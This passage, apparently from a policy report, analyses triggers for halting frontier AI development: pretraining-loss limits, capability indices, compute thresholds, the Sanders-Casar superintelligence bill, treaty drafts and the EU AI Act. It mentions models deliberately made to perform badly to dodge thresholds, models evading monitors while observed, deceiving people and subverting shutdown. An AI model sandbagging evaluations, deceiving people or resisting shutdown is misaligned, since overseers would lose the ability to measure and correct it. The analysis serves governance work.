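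The method works badly when models approach full marks. On the easy benchmark, a score of 99% implies an ability of 5.6 and a score of 99.9% an ability of 7.9. Those nine extra correct answers in a thousand change the ability estimate by more than the gap between the models in the previous example. To avoid this, an index needs a steady supply of harder tests, which somebody has to choose.

That choice affects the score. According to the companion notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are internal. Too few tests connect it to Epoch's public index for anyone to compare the two sets of scores directly. A government that received an index score from Anthropic would have to trust the company's private tests.

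A capability index reflects gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, a speed-up that came with reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time. A halt tied to loss would not have responded to that acceleration, though an index could have detected it only once the models were finished.

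### Comparing companies

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and loss is an average per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two companies' models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If the first company splits the file into 1,500 tokens and the second into 1,800, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70.

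Dividing the total by the number of characters in the text would solve this. When Davidmanheim raised the objection, OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard. He answered that people proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

The companies' test texts are harder to reconcile. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the values are on different scales, and Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable. A treaty could limit the slope instead, but a company that had fallen behind would show a steep slope merely by catching up, as gw thinks OpenAI did in 2026.

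Inspectors could avoid the problem by testing every model on their own text. Ivanov used material written after all his models had finished learning, including web pages and code, and adjusted for differences in tokenization. The models ranked similarly on all three of his mixtures of text, which also weakens Ord's suspicion that OpenAI's curve reflects a growing emphasis on code in training. If developers cannot see the common text beforehand, the main remaining obstacle to comparing companies is access, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have to let outsiders run base models that they do not release.

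Access would not stop a company from spoiling its own score. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token containing one, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler version is easy to imagine. A company with a model at 0.68 could train it to give one token in fifty a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which has a negative logarithm of 10. The reported loss would then be

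0.98 × 0.68 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 0.87

That is close to the value for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Inspectors who saw the loss token by token would notice such odd gaps, so a company would need a less obvious method. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, although he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Benchmarks have the same weakness, since a company can also make a model answer questions badly.

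### Which value is dangerous

Once the parties have agreed on the text, the adjustment for tokens and the limit, they can compare a system's loss with the limit, such as 0.69 with 0.70, without arguing over whether the system is generally intelligent. Loss is closer than any test in the earlier cases to the 8-kilogram plutonium figure in nuclear treaties that the lawyer on LessWrong admired.

Pretraining loss also gives earlier warning. Developers can track it during training, whereas a test of hacking or biology detects a capability only once the model has it. The best listed score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped from about 30% to almost 100% within six weeks, while OpenAI's loss, even at its recent pace, falls by about 0.013 a month.

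Choosing the loss value is difficult because nobody can derive from theory what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. By contrast, arms-control inspectors use the figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium because that is roughly what someone might need for a first bomb, and physicists can explain why. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after OpenAI had seen those abilities, and for the window ahead he predicts only that something important will happen.

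With hindsight, a limit of 0.80 looks well placed, because it would have stopped OpenAI shortly before its models gained transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. Someone defending it in 2025 would have had little evidence. OpenAI's loss had stayed near GPT-4's for two years, and a skeptic could have pointed out that models at that level were mostly harmless. The limit would also have prevented the mathematical results of 2026.

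Parties can agree on a limit without agreeing on why crossing it is dangerous. Speed limits work this way, since no one believes that driving becomes unsafe at exactly the posted speed. But states accept a somewhat arbitrary number more readily when they give up little by doing so, and a limit on pretraining loss would stop their most valuable research. The state with the lowest loss would want a lower limit, and it could cite the lack of evidence for the proposed one.

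Adding Kaplan's other measures would cover more dangers and require more such choices. Suppose a treaty set limits of 0.88 on loss and 140 on the index. If crossing either limit triggered a halt, the treaty would stop GPT-4.5 for its loss and o1 and o3 for their index scores. If a halt required crossing both, it would stop none of them. The parties would have to agree on how to combine the measures as well as on the limits. One of Kaplan's additions is the speed-up of research, for which METR's own analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

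Anthropic's disclosures weaken the case for limiting training compute instead, which might seem simpler. Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order would have missed them. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, which is a reason to limit a company's total supply of it rather than the size of one training run.

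The condition for lifting the limit is vaguer than the limit itself. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers may continue once they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, so they would need to agree that a new monitor works on models that may know they are being observed. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, and that people are unlikely to find out soon. Disputes about whether a monitor is good enough would replace disputes about whether a machine is intelligent, and a large amount of money would depend on the outcome.

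Stein-Perlman also points out that companies would keep finding better algorithms during the halt, and that a rival country might steal them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) draws the same worry from Kaplan's post. Once the limit was lifted, the next model could be much stronger than the last one anybody had tested. Stein-Perlman would rather cap developers' computing power, or make them wait before using new models, than restrict which models they may create.

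## Triggers in draft bans and treaties

A limit on pretraining loss would bind only the companies that agreed to it, but legislators and campaigners have drafted rules that would bind every developer in a country, or in every country that signed a treaty. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which combines a generality trigger, a list of named hazards and a compute threshold. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also have the State Department help pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence.

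*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill's wording is still useful evidence, because the drafters had to put both kinds of trigger into legal language.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The bill would permanently ban any system that meets either of two definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, gives the broader one, which covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Most specialists would call such a system AGI, not superintelligence. Chen and colleagues had already argued in *Nature* that current models reach human-level general intelligence.

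The bill as introduced sets a higher threshold, covering systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Matching people is no longer enough, and "most" is a stricter requirement than "a broad range". The difference could decide whether the strongest models on sale are legal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors announced their plan on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said could qualify as AGI. Prosecutors could have quoted him as evidence under the September 3 wording, but under the later wording OpenAI could have answered that Astra does not outperform people in most domains or tasks.

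The other definition concerns one catastrophic ability and covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The September 3 summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example, and the introduced text adds the destruction of humanity. Because this definition refers to an ability, it could in principle apply before any harm occurs, which partly answers the LessWrong lawyer's objection to bans that define their target by outcome. But nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to infer it from lesser abilities such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, and they would disagree about what those abilities together would let a model do.

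### Six precursor characteristics

The drafters dealt with that problem by also banning some of the lesser abilities. Del Schlangen writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one, and deployment includes use inside a company. Press accounts describe five of the six, and earlier cases offer evidence that current models have most of them.

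| Listed characteristic | Evidence from current or recent models |
|---|---|
| Can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development | Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for research automation |
| Can hack into computers | Claude Mythos Preview turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times |
| Can give uplift in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic has been unable to rule out significant help to novices since May 2025 |
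| Can deceive humans | Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the real person in 73% of Turing test games |
| Can modify its own functions | OpenAI's agents do some of the engineering on the company's own models |

The remaining characteristic probably concerns shutdown. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from the senator's office saying the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

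Schlangen objects that the list already describes models in use. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue over whether Anthropic's faster progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies run today. Schlangen adds that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

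The word "possess" could make the ban much broader. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, one of the models that passed the Turing test. If "deceive humans" covers passing that test, anyone with a copy of the model on a laptop would possess a banned system.

Supporters of the bill want it to apply to current AI. The sponsors cited what today's models can do as a reason to pass it. Stan quotes Sanders saying that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes". Roll Call reports his argument that it is irresponsible to let AI leaders build more advanced products if they admit they are losing control. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Some AI company employees also back the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely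 wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Cappelletti.

This answer is consistent, but it changes the list's purpose. A trigger marks how far developers may go before they must stop, and a condition that already holds cannot do that. Even without the list, the bill would immediately pause development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The list would then limit what could resume.

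Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI models, including carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Developers might find that requirement impossible to meet. If hacking ability comes with general coding skill, as Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests, the ban would in practice cover almost any strong coding model.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that AI law should attach liability to risky conditions before anyone is hurt, whatever the company intended, as product safety law and export controls already do. The bill bans precursors, which might satisfy that demand. But the post also asks for clear thresholds, and the bill gives no number for any of the abilities it lists. Drafters who wanted the ban to take effect later, when models became more dangerous, would have to specify how much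 hacking or deception is too much. They would then face the same dispute that companies have over what counts as "significant" help with biology.

### Marcus's objection

Opposition also came from people who want strict rules. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks the country may need a pause, perhaps for years. But he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI, calling it too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the proposal is naive about benchmarking, would let authoritarians manipulate the rules, and focuses on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

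Marcus wrote on September 3, before the bill's text was public, so he was responding to the looser definition. The introduced version sets a higher bar, which weakens his complaint about breadth, though the ban is still permanent. His point about benchmarks still applies. If a prison sentence depends on whether a system beats people in "most domains", someone has to count the domains, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the answer can depend on the test conditions.

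The sponsors propose diplomacy in response to the complaint that a pause would make the United States fall behind, but the domestic pause would start before any agreement existed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause for this reason. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China carries on. Sanders urged President Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. That week, Trump had told the United Nations he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

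### Casar's narrower ban

In November, Casar called for a narrower ban. The day after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support, Reason reports.

When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. That bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so the closest it comes to a definition is the first characteristic on its list. A separate law that copied this characteristic would ban any system that *can* automate AI research, even if a hospital used it only to read scans.

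A law could instead ban companies from using a capable model to build its successor, while letting them keep and sell the model. This would preserve most of the benefits, and inspectors would examine what a company does, which is easier than judging what a model might do. They would still need a line between banned and permitted use, since programmers in every industry use AI to write code. The law could, for example, cap the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays in a company's research organization, a figure OpenAI already tracks.

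A cap on the ratio would be easy to write but hard to enforce across borders. A company could lower its ratio by assigning the agents to a product team or hiring more people. A foreign government would also have trouble detecting a violation, because AI research runs on the company's own chips and looks much like any other computing from outside.

### What a rival government could check

An American court can order OpenAI to hand over its records, but it has no such power over a Chinese company. A treaty's trigger therefore has to be something each side can check on the other's territory, with whatever access the treaty grants.

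Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covers a proposal that contains almost nothing a rival could check. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the October 2025 statement, and its signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon. It would prohibit work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, another bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the statement's further condition of "strong public buy-in".

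Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the same institute. Aguirre would let work continue on narrow tools and on systems well below the current frontier. Developers could build systems of greater "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

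| Proposal | What brings on the restriction | Reason given | What a rival state could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | High training compute brings audits; a finding of unacceptable risk brings a pause | Nobody can anticipate every dangerous scenario | Compute, and the audit evidence if its own experts take part |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, from the start | Nobody can forecast which run will produce a dangerous system | Chips, where they are and how their owners use them |
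| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Uses and behaviors that governments have still to choose | Rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders | Depends on the line |
| October 2025 statement | Any development of superintelligence | No consensus yet that it can be safe and controllable | Very little |
| Aguirre's wording | More combined intelligence, generality and autonomy than current systems have | Narrow tools can continue, and developers must prove their case | Scores on shared tests, if inspectors can run the models |

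Compute is easiest to check because inspectors can work it out from hardware and time. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, roughly the rate of a leading 2023 chip. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes a billion chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days, so a thousand chips would finish it in under 12 days. An inspector who knows that a site's 1,000 chips spent the past week on other work can conclude that nobody completed such a run there that week.

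By the same arithmetic, a thousand chips of that kind draw one to two megawatts, a tiny fraction of what a large AI data center uses, so satellites would not reliably find a violation that small. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on tracking the chips and verifying what their owners do with them. Their draft, which puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition, would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is much harder to police, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without an unusual number of chips.

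They say the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in November 2025, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations now achieves what took about 3 × 10²⁴ in November 2025. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, rival governments would have to accept the auditors' view of the risk before any pause. METR's work at Anthropic suggests this would be hard, since even a team with no national interest at stake produced a wide range of estimates. But if experts from both sides had seen the same evidence, a government that rejected the auditors' view would at least know the evidence behind it.

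The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and by early December they had not. How well one state could check another's compliance depends on the red line. A ban on AI systems that pass themselves off as people is fairly easy to check once a product is on sale, because anyone can talk to it. Inspectors would need to run a model in a controlled setting to check a ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission. The ban on giving a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons may be the hardest to check, even if it is the easiest to agree on, because no nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command system.

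### Defining superintelligence so that inspectors need not find it

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could establish in time that an AI had this ability. If a developer breaks the treaty's limits without authorization from its international agency, the draft therefore has the parties assume that the developer is trying to create superintelligence.

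Inspectors would then only have to prove that a developer exceeded a limit without permission. Nuclear inspectors similarly report undeclared material without first proving that anyone meant to build a bomb. The generality definition still states the purpose of the treaty, but enforcement starts with something inspectors can measure. However, the presumption would not apply to a developer who found a way to build a dangerous system within the limits.

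Definitions also need to agree across borders. A British member of Parliament has introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the group is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. If each country chooses its own wording, the same model could be legal in one and banned in another. For example, GPT-6 Astra might be illegal under the wording of September 3 but legal under the draft treaty's definition, since almost nobody thinks it could destroy humanity.

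Aguirre's wording avoids much of this by comparing new systems with existing ones in named areas (software development, hacking and autonomous work). A treaty could name one existing model as the reference. Inspectors would run the new model and the reference on the same private tests and need to establish only which was stronger. They would still have to decide how to treat a model that is better at software development but worse at autonomous work. They would also need access to unreleased models and some defense against developers who deliberately make a model perform badly.

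A fixed reference would affect countries unequally. Developers whose models are weaker than the reference model could keep working until they matched it, while the leading developer would have to stop at once or make its case to the authority. The leading state would probably demand something in return for agreeing, and it would have the most to offer or withhold.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause and would rather give one government the power to intervene than set a permanent limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes legislation requiring the leading American companies to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their offices. The government could block training that it judged too risky. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model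 to help build the next one.

Such a law would mix the two kinds of trigger. The power to block depends on an official's judgment of risk, and the waiting period depends on a jump in general ability. The wait is unusual in having a fixed end, which keeps the lost progress small and means that nobody would need to agree that it was safe to go on. Suppose a new model would make a company's research 50% faster. In 90 days with the model, the company would do 135 days' worth of work at the old pace, so by waiting it would lose 45 days of progress. The delay applies again with each much stronger model, which slows the feedback loop that Davidson describes but doesn't stop it.

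David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would shape the rules that govern them. Anthropic does have an interest in how the law turns out, though the waiting period would burden the leading company most. A rival state could learn little about compliance from outside, because using a new model internally leaves no public trace. The evaluators inside the companies would see that use, and a treaty could place foreign evaluators beside them if governments allowed it.

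### Scrutiny first, then a decision

Several laws and drafts use both kinds of trigger. A system comes under scrutiny because of its breadth or compute, and what happens next depends on specific dangers. The European Union's AI Act, the most developed example in force, works in stages.

1. **Generality.** The rules apply to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
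2. **Systemic risk.** Stricter rules apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ training operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.
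3. **Assessment.** The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.
4. **Named hazards.** A voluntary code of practice from 2025 singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

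The Commission can require changes to a model, have it withdrawn from the European market, and fine its developer. So a generality trigger already operates in law, and companies have not spent years arguing that their chatbots are too narrow to be general-purpose models. One reason is that the Commission can fall back on numerical thresholds. The other is that the first stage mostly requires documentation and testing, so companies have little reason to fight over a vague definition.

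The LessWrong post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* predicts that an AGI ban modeled on the Act would be too weak, with civil fines, enforcement after the fact, and companies that satisfy the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. The Commission could evaluate Astra only once the model was on sale, which supports the point about late enforcement. A model that escapes control or helps automate research inside a company could do its damage before it goes on sale.

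A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, S. 2938, would apply scrutiny earlier. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its oversight program in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The listed dangers include loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". The text on Congress.wiki would prohibit anyone from deploying such a system without complying, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations, and provides for planning in case superintelligence seems likely.

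The first stage of Hawley's bill is already outdated, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below its compute threshold and would have been outside the Department of Energy's authority. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The European threshold is ten times lower, so models are less likely to fall below it, and the Commission can also cover models that do.

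Drafters can update an outdated threshold, but a two-stage rule has a deeper weakness. If a system's breadth triggers an inspection and only listed hazards justify a halt, inspectors may examine a system that is dangerous in an unlisted way and have no grounds to stop it.

The invented example from the discussion of unlisted routes can illustrate how large this effect might be. In that example, the list stopped 56% of dangerous systems in time. It missed 30% because nobody had listed the danger and 14% because the tests failed, and a general trigger fired in half of those cases. Suppose the general trigger only opens an inspection, inspectors can prove 40% of the dangers that reach them, and they wrongly halt 10% of the safe systems they examine.

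| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped in time, out of 5 | Safe runs stopped, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 2.8 | about 5 |
| Inspection, with a halt only for listed hazards | 2.9 | about 7 |
| Inspection, with a halt for any serious danger | 3.2 | about 7 |
| General trigger that halts at once | 3.9 | about 23 |

If only listed hazards can trigger a halt, the extra stage raises the share of dangers stopped from 56% to only about 59%, because inspectors can act only on the 14% that the tests missed. Letting them halt for any serious danger raises it to 65%, with about four needless halts for each extra danger stopped, compared with 16 for the immediate halt. These figures depend heavily on the 40%. Inspectors who found a new kind of danger would have to convince a government that wanted to continue, and between rival states they might rarely succeed.

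The European code tries to close the gap by also requiring companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. But the company initially decides whether it has found one, and it has a commercial interest in releasing its product. Aguirre's wording is stricter because it would keep any system that exceeds the current frontier off limits until the developer shows that it is under control. This would cover unlisted dangers too, since nobody would need to identify the danger first.

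Most of the false alarms would come back, however. In the example, about 18 more safe runs would stop until their developers convinced the authority that continuing was safe, and how long that took would depend on what the authority accepted as proof. If Stein-Perlman is right that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence of safety, those runs would not restart soon. A rule meant to start with an inspection would then work much like the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, except that it would start later and depend on measurements that are harder to make.
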